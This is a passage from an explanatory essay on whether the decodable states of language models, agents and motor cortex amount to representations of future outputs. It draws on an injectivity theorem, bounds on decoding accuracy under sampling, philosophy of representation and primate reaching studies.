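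5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore preserves the result.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and context, smooth activation functions of this kind, random initial weights and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use suitable activation functions. The optimizer assumption matches practice less well, because the theorem as stated covers ordinary gradient descent, on the full data or in small batches, while developers usually train large models with adaptive methods such as Adam. Someone could also deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

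To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two vectors as the same if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no such pair in any layer of any model. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no match among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models. These tests also give some support for extending the result to the middle layers, which researchers often probe. The proof should apply there too, because the lower layers of a transformer form a smaller transformer.

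In another test, the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox followed each of 10,000 different Wikipedia passages. The next token was "dog" every time, but the last vectors all differed. The last vector evidently retains information about earlier text that doesn't affect the next word.

The theorem also holds before training. A network with random weights produces gibberish, but its last-token vector still determines all of its later output. Decodability in principle is therefore not evidence of what a network has learned. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt, that information is still present.

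The result covers only text that the model generates. Researchers often run a model on text written by a person and use a probe to predict a later word from the model's state at an earlier position. The writer chose that word, so the model's earlier state does not determine it.

### Finite precision and linear access

The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many different vectors. GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 numbers, which at sixteen-bit precision can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, or about $10^{3699}$. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{4814}$ texts of 1,024 tokens, so many of these texts must share a vector. Some sharing is unavoidable once texts reach 787 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors of 4,096 numbers at the same precision and a vocabulary of about 128,000, it is unavoidable from 3,863 tokens, far below the model's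 maximum context.

Nearly all of these texts are random strings that nobody would write, so real prompts may never collide. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes invertibility for arbitrary inputs, which language models lack, from invertibility for the restricted set of inputs they receive. It treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

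Nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from a single vector. SipIt, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues propose, needs the vectors at all positions of one layer. It starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces the recorded vector, then moves to the next. On GPT-2 small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. A decoder with only the last vector could in principle try whole prompts until one matched and then run the model forward, but it would be computing the continuation itself.

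Injectivity guarantees that different prompts give different vectors. Linear decoding also requires prompts with similar continuations to lie on the same side of a flat boundary, which injectivity does not guarantee. In the doubling map, for example, the number $x$ determines its entire future, but a threshold on $x$ is nearly useless for predictions ten steps ahead.

### The ceiling under sampling

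Under sampling, the state fixes only the probabilities of later outputs. Pakniyat shows that the text is then a *Markov chain*. Let $p_k(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the output $k$ steps ahead is $y$, given the state $s$. This is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that have $y$ at that step.

A decoder $D$ must commit to one answer for each state, and that answer is right with probability $p_k(D(s) \mid s)$. No answer does better than the likeliest one. Averaged over the states in the test,

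$$\text{accuracy of } D = \mathbb{E}\big[p_k(D(s) \mid s)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y p_k(y \mid s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound for every decoder, linear or not, though a decoder may score slightly higher on a particular test set by luck.

Suppose each word is one token and a model has written "She took the train to". The only possible continuations, "Paris and visited the Louvre before going home" and "Rome and visited the Colosseum before going home", are equally likely.

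| Tokens ahead | Possible outputs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Rome | 50% |
| 2 to 4 | and, visited, the | 100% |
| 5 | Louvre, Colosseum | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | before, going, home | 100% |

A decoder that reads the state before the draw can name the landmark at most half the time on average. Once the program has drawn "Paris", the maximum accuracy for the landmark rises to 100%. The maximum does not always fall as the decoder predicts further ahead, because branches can merge again. If 30% of the test states came before an even fork like this and the others allowed only one output, the maximum would be 85%, and a probe that scored 80% could improve by at most 5 percentage points.

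Predicting an entire continuation is much harder than predicting a single token. If the most likely token at each step never has a probability above 0.9, no 20-token continuation has a probability above $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

Temperature changes the ceiling on how accurately future outputs can be predicted. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the first token's probability to about 0.79. Two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at every temperature above zero.

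A researcher can estimate the ceiling by generating many continuations from each state and counting how often the most common output occurs. Small samples make the estimate too high. With two continuations per state, the estimate for two equally likely outputs averages 75% instead of 50%, because both continuations agree half the time.

Programs usually get their random draws from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the system's state includes the generator's state, the system is deterministic again and the ceiling returns to 100%. But the model's activations contain no information about future draws, so the ceiling for a probe on the activations is the same as before.

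### Agents and their environments

An agent, like the random networks that receive observations, is a closed system only together with its environment. In a deterministic puzzle such as Sokoban, the rules and the player's move fix the next position. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, its memory and the board together fix every later move. The agent's memory alone is enough only if it contains everything about the board that will affect those moves.

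By contrast, suppose an agent in a card game will bet if the next card from a full, shuffled deck is red and fold if it is black. Someone who knows the agent's memory and the order of the deck can predict the action with certainty. No decoder that reads only the memory can average more than 50% accuracy, because the agent has no information about the deck's order. If the dealer shuffles again before drawing, even the memory and the current order are not enough to predict the action with certainty. The ceiling formula also covers these cases if $s$ is whatever the decoder can read and the probabilities are conditioned on $s$.

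Language models that use tools alternate between running as closed systems and receiving outside input. In Pakniyat's description, the model writes until it produces a token that calls a tool, then generation stops and the program adds the tool's result to the text. Under greedy decoding, the model is a closed system up to the call. If the tool is a calculator, the call determines the result, so the model and calculator together remain a closed system. A web search or a user's reply brings in information that the model's state did not contain.

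### How much the argument predicts

| System | What the decoder reads | Highest average accuracy in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, greedy decoding, no new input | The text so far, or the cache and the newest token, with batch and hardware fixed | 100% |
| The same model | One vector at the last token | 100% in exact arithmetic under the injectivity theorem, possibly less at finite precision |
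| Language model, sampling | The text or the activations | The average probability of the likeliest output |
| Language model, sampling | The text and the random generator's state | 100% |
| Agent with fixed choices in a deterministic puzzle | The agent's memory and the puzzle's position | 100% |
| Agent that receives new observations | The agent's memory | The average probability of the likeliest action, given that memory |

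These figures are upper limits for any decoder. The argument does not determine a linear probe's score, which may be anywhere from that of a constant guess up to the limit in the table.

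## What would make a decodable state a representation

Even a perfect probe does not show what a state represents, or whether it represents anything. Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light at the entrance to a corridor and reaches a junction five steps later. Training rewarded it for turning left after green and right after red, and it now does so every time. A linear probe on its memory just after it sees the light predicts the turn without error on held-out runs. The memory might represent the coming turn or the light. It might also represent nothing and be only an initial condition, like the pendulum's state.

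### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists meet this problem when they decode information from the brain. In a typical experiment, people look at pictures while a scanner measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers then test whether a linear classifier, a linear probe that sorts patterns into categories, can tell which kind of picture a person saw. If it can, many conclude that the region represents the difference. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the *decoder's dictum*, the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence of what those patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false even on their undemanding definition of a representation as an internal state that carries information and has its role in the system because of that information.

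They first reconstruct the case for the dictum. Successful decoding shows that the information is present in the activity. If a region represents something, the rest of the brain must have some way to read it, so whatever a region represents must be decodable. Researchers often model a neuron as computing a weighted sum of the signals it receives, just as a linear classifier does. A neuron could therefore extract any information that the classifier can. Some researchers even define "explicit" information as information that a linear readout can recover.

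However, a neuron that could extract the information may not exist. A classifier looks for any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" for this reason. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists know much about how cells encode the orientation of a line. Voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that do this, yet classifiers can decode orientation from voxels. Researchers still disagree about why. The classifiers may exploit slightly uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture.

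Higher decoding accuracy also does not show which region specializes in a feature. In one comparison, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, which specializes in motion. Failure to decode a feature does not show that a region doesn't represent it. Single-cell recordings show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

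Some of these difficulties come from the scanner, and they disappear in an artificial network, where a researcher can record every activation exactly. The next layer also computes weighted sums, so a linear probe resembles the system's own readout more closely than it does in a brain. But a probe on a network can just as easily use information that the network ignores. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that both differ between left-turn and right-turn runs, and every later computation gives $b$ a weight of zero. A probe on $b$ predicts the turn perfectly, although $b$ has no effect on what the agent does.

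One remedy is to check whether the decoded information correlates with behaviour. In a study of shape recognition, classifiers could decode a shape's category from early visual areas and from a later region, the lateral occipital cortex. Decoding succeeded on trials where people answered correctly and failed where they answered wrongly only in the later region, which suggests that their answers depended on it. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without itself supplying it. The remedy is weaker still for future actions, because the decoded quantity is the behaviour itself, and so any successful probe, including the one on $b$, predicts behaviour.

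Ritchie and colleagues suggest using a psychological model to link the arrangement of activity patterns to finer details of behaviour. For example, signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make difficult judgements, implies that people should respond more slowly to items near the boundary between two categories. Consistent with this, two studies found that people responded faster when their brain activity patterns lay farther from a classifier's boundary. The classifier was not fitted to response times, so the match was additional evidence. A comparable result in the corridor would be that small disturbances reverse the agent's turn mostly on runs where its memory lies near the probe's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that such results settle what a region represents.

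A decoder can also succeed with features that the system does not use, if they are systematically related to features it does use. In one simulation, each number from 0 to 99,999 was written as five decimal digits and as 17 binary digits, with the binary digits standing in for brain activity. A linear regression, fitted to 90% of the numbers, predicted the binary digits from the decimal digits. On the remaining 10,000 numbers, its prediction was closer to the correct binary pattern than to about 70% of the other patterns, compared with 50% by chance. The binary code contains no decimal digits, but the regression works because the two codes are related. For instance, the highest binary digit is 1 only for numbers from 65,536 upwards, which all begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9.

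The agent's light and its turn are related even more closely, since green always leads to left. A probe that researchers label "left turn" would work just as well if the memory contained only the colour of the light.

### The Watt governor

Philosophers have debated a similar question about James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. A spindle turned by the engine's flywheel carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

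In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how a mind could work without representations. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor does not go through these steps. Its arms follow the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

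where $\theta$ is the angle of the arms, $\omega$ is the engine speed, and $n$, $g$, $l$ and $r$ stand for gearing, gravity, arm length and friction. A second equation describes how the angle affects the engine speed through the valve. On van Gelder's view, these equations explain the governor completely, and calling the angle a representation of the speed adds nothing.

Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. The speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put it into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Anyone who explains the governor has to mention this, whether or not they use the word "representation".

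Van Gelder had also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and that the two do not correlate properly anyway, because the arms lag behind the engine. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, but says that the angle also represents the speed because the valve uses it. He replies to the point about lag that a representation can be inaccurate. Van Gelder's last argument, which he considered the deepest, was that angle and speed continually determine each other, and that "standing for" is too simple a notion for such a relationship. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand for something and also help to change it.

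Bechtel and van Gelder largely agree that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it. They disagree about whether a state becomes a stand-in when it is used by a *consumer*, the part of the system that responds to it. Bechtel thinks it does if the state carries information and the consumer uses it because it carries that information. Van Gelder thinks a link in a causal loop does not become a stand-in just because the next link responds to it.

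Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people resist Bechtel's conclusion because the arms push the valve shut, which looks more like force than information. Hutson replies that many other devices, such as an electric sensor and a motor, could have done the same job, so the arms' role does not depend on the particular force they exert.

Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, adds an argument from Nielsen, who solved the equation above for the engine speed:

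$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\theta + r\dfrac{d\theta}{dt}}{\cos\theta \sin\theta}}.$$

Nielsen's formula decodes the exact speed at every moment from the arms' angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, so the arms' motion carries the speed without lag. The valve does not apply this formula, however, because the linkage sets its opening from the angle alone. The formula therefore shows that the speed is decodable from the arms. Inferring from this that the arms represent the speed would rely on the decoder's dictum, and Bechtel's argument about the valve is stronger than that inference.

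That argument does not transfer easily to future actions. In the governor, information flows from the engine to the arms to the valve, and the arms stand for the engine, which is the source of the information. In the corridor, information flows from the light to the memory to the turn. By Bechtel's standard, the memory stands for the light, because the computation that produces the turn uses the memory to respond to the light. The turn is what this consumer does with the information. For a state to stand for the turn, a consumer would have to use that state to take account of the turn.

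Circadian clocks, Bechtel's own example in the later paper, show what this could look like. In many organisms, the concentrations of certain molecules rise and fall about once a day. Like a pendulum, such a clock keeps oscillating without outside cues, at least for a while, and its present state largely determines its later ones. Unlike the pendulum, it guides other processes. Fruit flies emerge from their pupae at dawn, and animals that have missed sleep still tend to wait for their usual time to sleep. In experiments on mammals, destroying the central clock eliminated the daily rhythm, and transplanting a clock from a donor restored it. The clock can also be wrong, because its period is not exactly 24 hours. Without daylight to correct it, it drifts from the true time and the animal acts too early or too late.

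### Dynamics and representation together

If Bechtel is right, a system can have both a dynamical and a representational description. Van Gelder himself accepted, in a book introduction written with Robert Port, that states, trajectories and attractors (the patterns into which a system settles) can all represent things. Hutson gives the example that each odour a rabbit has learned to recognize appears to correspond to its own repeating cycle of activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. Differential equations describe how the activity enters the cycle, while the representational description relates the cycle to an odour. Preparatory activity in motor cortex can also be described in both ways, and a good dynamical model of it does not by itself rule out a representation.

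But not every dynamical system has a useful representational description. A pendulum has none, although its equations are as good as the governor's. Some systems with a memory also lack one. As Hutson notes, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer accepts that any agent that does more than react to the present needs an internal state, but he does not equate such a state with a representation.

Anthony Chemero raised a more serious objection, that even if the governor contains representations, the equations already explain its behaviour. Bechtel answers that the equations describe the same states that carry the information, and that a controller needs information about what it controls. The representational description also generalizes better. It leads us to expect that the governor would still work if an engineer replaced its arms with any other part that conveyed the speed in a form the valve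 could use, even though the equation for the arms would no longer apply.

### What Ramsey, Shea and Harding require

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks what a state must do to count as a representation, which he calls the "job description" challenge. Many states respond reliably to one event and help cause another, but Ramsey argues that this only makes them relays. A falling domino is a relay in this sense, and it carries information about the dominoes before and after it. A map does a different job, because its user can consult it in place of the territory.

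A memory does not meet Ramsey's challenge if it only switches to one of two values when the agent sees the light and then triggers a turn at the junction. The memory would come closer if the agent used it to work out the consequences of turning left, found that they included a locked door, and changed its mind. It would then stand in for a turn the agent had not made.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from a system's success at tasks that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped it to perform. In his account, a state represents something if the two stand in an *exploitable relation*, such as a correlation or a matching structure, that helps to explain the success. The agent succeeds because, when it reaches the junction, its memory still correlates with the colour of the light. The memory's correlation with the turn does not explain the success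 in the same way, because succeeding at this task means making the correct turn.

If the agent also had to switch on a lamp before the junction, on the side it will turn toward, the correlation between the memory and the turn would help explain how the lamp comes on at the correct side. Shea also allows for *directive* representations, which specify what is to happen rather than describe what is the case. The memory might then be an instruction to turn left, even without the lamp. Ramsey would presumably ask how such an instruction differs from a trigger.

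Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a language model's internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is evidence that a state meets the first criterion. Experimenters can test the second by changing the agent's memory and checking whether its turn changes too.

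The criterion of misrepresentation causes an unexpected difficulty. Suppose an experimenter uses activation patching to copy the memory from a green run into a red run, and the agent turns left. The memory is wrong about the light, which was red, but right about the turn. The patch shows that the memory can misrepresent the past, but it also causes the turn that the memory predicts.

### Whether a state can be wrong about the future it causes

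Most accounts require that a representation can be wrong. Ruth Millikan's account, as Bechtel presents it, doesn't even require a representation to be right often. An instrument built to detect radiation leaks still represents leaks even if all its alarms are false, because its function for its users is to indicate leaks. But a state that causes a future action seems unable to be wrong if it represents whatever follows it.

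An obvious reply is that intentions can be thwarted. A person who intends to turn left may find the road closed. Similarly, the agent in the corridor may have "left" in memory but fail to turn left because there is a barrier at the junction. This can happen even if the agent and the corridor together are deterministic, since the barrier was not part of the agent's memory.

A plan and the later action can also differ without any barrier, because the complete state determines the action and a representation is normally only part of that state. Suppose the agent's battery loses charge at every step, and a low battery makes it turn right towards a charger whatever the light was. On some runs, the part of the memory that the light sets is "left" at the entrance, but the charge is already so low that the agent will turn right. A decoder with access to both the memory and the charge correctly predicts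 "right", although the part that might be a plan is still "left". The most accurate probe may therefore hide the cases that matter most, where the plan and the action differ.

Still, a thwarted intention is not obviously false. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the notes of a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's notes do not match the basket, the notes are wrong, whereas a mismatch with the shopper's list is a mistake in what he bought. Someone who treats the agent's memory as an instruction can likewise say that when the barrier stops the agent, the instruction is unfulfilled and not a false prediction.

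This answer is reasonable, but on its own it applies too widely. If someone removes a domino from the middle of a row, the first domino falls and the last one does not, but nobody would say that the first domino gave an instruction that went unfulfilled. Something has to make the missing event a failure. Training might do so for the agent, since it shaped the memory to produce correct turns. But something can have the function of causing an event without representing that event. A designer shapes a trigger to produce an effect, and a jammed trigger does not misrepresent anything.

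The lamp is a clearer case of error. If the agent lights the left lamp because its memory is "left", and then has to turn right, the wrong lamp is on. The computation that controls the lamp used the memory as information about what the agent was about to do, and that information was wrong. In this use the memory works like the detective's notes, even if it works like the shopper's list for the computation that makes the turn. A state can do both jobs at once, just as a driver's intention to turn left can guide her turn while she also relies on it to choose which way to signal.

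An agent would provide further evidence of representation if it met the barrier, took a detour and still reached the room on the left, while the same component of its memory stayed unchanged until it arrived. Unlike anything in a domino, that component would appear to specify the room, and the agent's movements would count as successes or failures depending on whether they led there.

### What the accounts imply for the three tests

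These accounts provide different reasons to look for a horizon-invariant encoding, for abstraction and for reuse.

The argument for horizon-invariance is that a representation must be in a format its consumer can use. Bechtel emphasizes this requirement, and Ritchie and colleagues make it central to their criticism of decoding. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. If a computation inside it uses information about the coming turn at several moments and reads it with one fixed weighted sum, the turn must be encoded in the same way each time. When a system's state rotates, a researcher can decode the turn at every horizon only by fitting new weights for each one, which a consumer with fixed weights cannot do.

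A representation does not always need a stable code. A consumer might need the information only once, or an agent might benefit from distinguishing "left in five steps" from "left in four". A code that counts down in an orderly way could qualify under Chemero's definition of representation, which Bechtel quotes with approval. The definition requires a family of related states, in which changes in the representation correspond to changes in what it stands for and the consumer adapts accordingly. Stability is also not sufficient, because a memory of the green light may stay the same all the way down the corridor without representing the turn.

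Testing for abstraction can distinguish an encoding of the light from an encoding of the turn, and Shea's account gives the clearest reason to do it. Suppose the agent also learns to turn left after a high tone. If the same encoding appears after the green light and after the tone, the colour cannot explain why it helps in both cases. The encoding might be of the turn, or of the room to which the turn leads. An experimenter could check by starting the agent from the other end of the building, where the same room is on the right. The encoding should then change if it is of the turn, but stay the same if it is of the room. The simulation with binary and decimal digits also supports this kind of test, because it shows how easily a decoder can succeed with features that are only related to the encoded ones.

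Ramsey's challenge points most directly to reuse, which Bechtel's emphasis on consumers and Harding's criterion of use also support. The computation that makes the turn could treat the memory only as a trigger, but a computation that controls the lamp, or checks whether the left door is locked, has to respond to a turn that has not happened yet. If experimenters change the memory and the lamp changes to match the new turn, they have evidence of this second use. They would also have to rule out that the lamp simply responds to the remembered light, so reuse is most convincing when combined with abstraction. Experimenters can test for both by intervening on trained networks.

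Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that there is a further fact about whether the memory "really" represents the turn. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that philosophers have spent too much effort defining representation and should ask how the concept is useful in science. He answers that it lets researchers use the structure of one domain as a model of another. An engineer who treats voltages as 1s and 0s, for example, can use logic to understand a circuit. Researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, similarly describe a pin that moves in a slot in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. For Richmond's purposes, it does not matter whether the device represents the moon in a philosopher's strict sense.

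Richmond nevertheless calls his account realist, and it limits where researchers can apply the label. A model is accurate only if its parts correspond to causally relevant parts of the system. If researchers describe the agent's memory as "the coming left turn", their model should predict what happens to the lamp, the detour and the turn when they alter that memory. A probe's accuracy does not test those predictions. On Richmond's view, tests for horizon-invariance, abstraction and reuse would help show how far the description is useful, and a simple relay could be a borderline case that no experiment needs to resolve.

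## Recordings from motor cortex before a movement

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether brain activity before a movement represents that movement or only sets it up. Much of the evidence comes from the delayed-reach task. A monkey touches a spot at the centre of a screen and a target appears, but the monkey must keep its hand still until a go signal, which may come up to a second later. During this delay, the activity of its arm muscles barely changes, but many neurons in the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex change their firing rates in a way that depends on which reach is coming.

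On the older view, a neuron's firing rate represents some feature of the movement, such as its direction or speed. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, trace this view to research on vision, where neurons respond to properties of what an animal sees. In the 1980s, experimenters found that the firing rate $D$ of many motor cortex neurons during a reach roughly follows a cosine:

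$$D = b + a\cos(\theta - \theta_{\text{PD}}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of the reach, $b$ is a baseline, $a$ is the strength of the effect, and $\theta_{\text{PD}}$ is the neuron's *preferred direction*, for which it fires most. A neuron's *tuning* is how its rate varies across reaches. The sum of many neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how far the neuron's rate is above baseline, points close to the direction in which the hand moves. Engineers have used this sum in brain-machine interfaces, which let a person or animal control a device through recorded brain activity.

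The simplest way to extend this view to the delay is to treat preparation as a weak version of movement. A neuron that fires strongly during a rightward reach would fire weakly while the monkey prepares that reach, and the reach would begin when the activity crossed a threshold.

### What activity during the delay predicts

In *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010) tested the threshold view on three monkeys. Two made straight reaches in seven directions, at two distances and two speeds, which gave 28 kinds of reach. The third made straight reaches and curved ones around virtual barriers, in sets of 27 or 108 kinds. Single electrodes recorded 310 neurons in the primary motor cortex and the adjacent part of the premotor cortex. Electrode arrays in the third monkey provided another 146 recordings, some of which mixed signals from several neurons.

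For each neuron, the experimenters calculated the average firing rate before and during each kind of reach, then correlated the two sets of rates. If the threshold view is right, the correlation should be high. The mean correlation was 0.21 for the first monkey and 0.19 for the second. For the third, it was 0.06 in single-electrode recordings and 0.13 in array recordings. Individual neurons varied widely. One had a correlation of 0.72, while another had a correlation of −0.62, meaning it tended to fire most before the reaches during which it fired least. The average correlation began to fall about 200 milliseconds before the hand moved and was near zero when the movement started.

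A neuron's activity during preparation was therefore a poor guide to its own activity during the reach. To find out what it did predict, Churchland and colleagues fitted the preparatory rates of each neuron with a weighted sum of a few numbers that describe each reach:

$$x_n \approx b_0 + S\beta_n.$$

The vector $x_n$ lists the neuron's rate before each kind of reach, each row of $S$ describes one kind of reach, and $\beta_n$ contains the weights. This is a linear regression, like a linear probe, except that it predicts the neuron's rate from the movement.

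The numbers in $S$ could be the reach's endpoint, its endpoint and peak speed, its initial velocity, or some other set. The experimenters also built descriptions with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. They applied it separately to the hand's motion, the muscles' electrical activity, and the activity of all the other recorded neurons during the reach.

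They scored each description on kinds of reach that they had left out of the fit. Many descriptions did reasonably well, because endpoint, speed and muscle activity all correlate with one another, but the description built from the other neurons' activity during the movement scored highest in every data set. Preparatory activity lingering into the period they analysed does not explain this result, because the description kept 94% of its score for the first two monkeys and 97% for the third when they used only activity from the moment the hand began to move. Among descriptions with only three numbers, the one made up of the target's position and the instructed speed also did very well in the task with two speeds, and other descriptions fitted some individual neurons better.

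### Preparation as an initial condition

Churchland and colleagues explain both results with the *initial-condition hypothesis*, which several researchers had already proposed. It holds that activity during the delay brings the motor cortex into a suitable state, and that the dynamics starting from this state produce the activity that drives the movement. The Stanford Daily's *Researchers examine complex neuron activity in movement planning* (2010) reports a comparison with a pendulum, which one first pushes to the left to make it swing to the right. The push need not resemble the swing that follows.

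A rotating state shows why single neurons are misleading. Suppose that the activities of two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, rotate in the plane once the movement begins, like the rotating point used earlier to illustrate linear dynamics. After a turn through an angle $\varphi$, the first neuron's activity is

$$x_1\cos\varphi - x_2\sin\varphi.$$

If the two starting values vary equally and independently across reaches, the correlation between the first neuron's starting activity and its later activity is $\cos\varphi$. It falls from 1 to 0 after a quarter turn and to −1 after half a turn. In a simulation of this kind with 25 starting states, Churchland and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between a unit's preparatory activity and its average activity during the simulated movement.

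The same system explains why the regression works. In a linear system, the whole pattern of movement activity is a linear function of the starting state. If different starting states lead to different movement activity, the starting state is also a linear function of that activity, so each neuron's starting activity is a weighted sum of the strengths of the later patterns. This holds approximately for a nonlinear system if its dynamics are close enough to linear.

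The coming reach is decodable on both views, since different reaches must start from different states even if preparatory activity is only an initial condition, so decoding could not settle the dispute. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of this research, reports that the states before different reaches occupy different regions. Researchers took the weak correlations within neurons and the success of the description based on later neural activity as evidence for the initial-condition hypothesis.

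The weak correlations are strong evidence against the threshold view, but they do not rule out representation. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that preparatory activity might represent unmeasured features of the reach, and that movement activity might represent similar features in a different way. The description based on movement activity would then probably still predict preparatory activity best, because the other descriptions would lack the right features. They also say that the two views are "not necessarily at odds", since even if preparatory activity represents a reach's endpoint, some dynamics must still turn it into commands for the muscles. They expect those dynamics to be complex and nonlinear, in which case the endpoint should have predicted preparatory activity best. Their results are therefore mainly evidence that preparatory activity does not represent the particular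 quantities they tested.

### Rotations during a reach

If preparation sets an initial condition, orderly dynamics should follow. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for such dynamics in 469 single neurons and 364 array recordings from four monkeys. Some of these recordings came from the three monkeys in the 2010 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

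They reduced the population's activity to six principal components and fitted the equation

$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M^\top = -M,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state. The condition on $M$ permits only rotation. In two dimensions, the equation turns the state about the origin at a constant speed.

The plane with the strongest rotation captured an average of 28% of the variance in the data, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together. The neural state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches that curved in opposite ways. Its position at the end of preparation determined the size and timing of the rotation. The rotation was unexpected because the reaches were not rhythmic.

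The measured speeds fit the earlier correlations quite well. In the two monkeys that made straight reaches, the state turned at about 9 to 13 radians per second, or a quarter turn in 0.12 to 0.18 seconds. The rotation starts about 0.15 seconds before the hand moves. If rotation in the first plane accounted for all of the activity, the correlation between a neuron's activity and its preparatory activity should reach zero at about the time the movement begins, as it did in the 2010 data.

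To check whether ordinary tuning could produce the same pattern, the experimenters simulated neurons that responded to the hand's direction and speed. The simulated populations did not rotate consistently, and neither did recorded muscle activity. Faster reaches produced larger rotations of the neural state but not faster ones, whereas activity that represented velocity should unfold more quickly in a faster movement.

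In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) objected to the analysis. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the objection, any population whose neurons peak at different times, in a sequence that depends on the reach, will appear to rotate. For example, if one neuron fires a brief burst and a second fires just afterwards, a plot of one against the other traces a loop. This would happen whether the first neuron drives the second or both follow signals from elsewhere. In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) attribute the rotations to waves of neural activity.

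Rotations also appear when a movement has not been prepared. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, monkeys held a posture until a sudden load displaced the arm by about three centimetres, then moved the arm back. During the correction, activity rotated in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. A rotation therefore does not show that the motor cortex is generating a movement by itself from a prepared state. According to Wang and colleagues, later studies tended to accept that the rotation is a by-product of the analysis, but still found that a dynamical model explains the population's activity during a reach better than tuning does.

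### Preparing without moving

Neurons in the motor cortex send signals to the spinal cord, yet their activity during the delay doesn't move the arm. On the threshold view, this is because the activity is too weak or some other signal blocks it. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed instead, in *Cortical activity in the null space*, that the effects of different neurons on the muscles cancel out.

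Suppose the command to a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates. Before a rightward reach, the first neuron's rate rises by 10 spikes per second and the second's falls by 10. Before a leftward reach, they do the opposite. The sum stays the same in both cases, so the command to the muscle does not change. The difference between the rates changes by +20 or −20, and a linear probe can read the direction of the reach from it. Kaufman and colleagues call activity *output-null* if it cancels in this way and *output-potent* if it does not.

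Output-null activity can still determine later output. In the earlier notation for linear systems, it satisfies $Cx = 0$, but the output $k$ steps later, $CA^kx$, need not be zero. For example, when the rotating point lies on the vertical axis, its output is zero, but three steps later the output reaches its largest magnitude. Kaufman and colleagues found evidence that the motor cortex prepares reaches in this way. They also found that the same mechanism largely explains why preparatory activity is weaker in the primary motor cortex than in the premotor cortex that sends signals to it.

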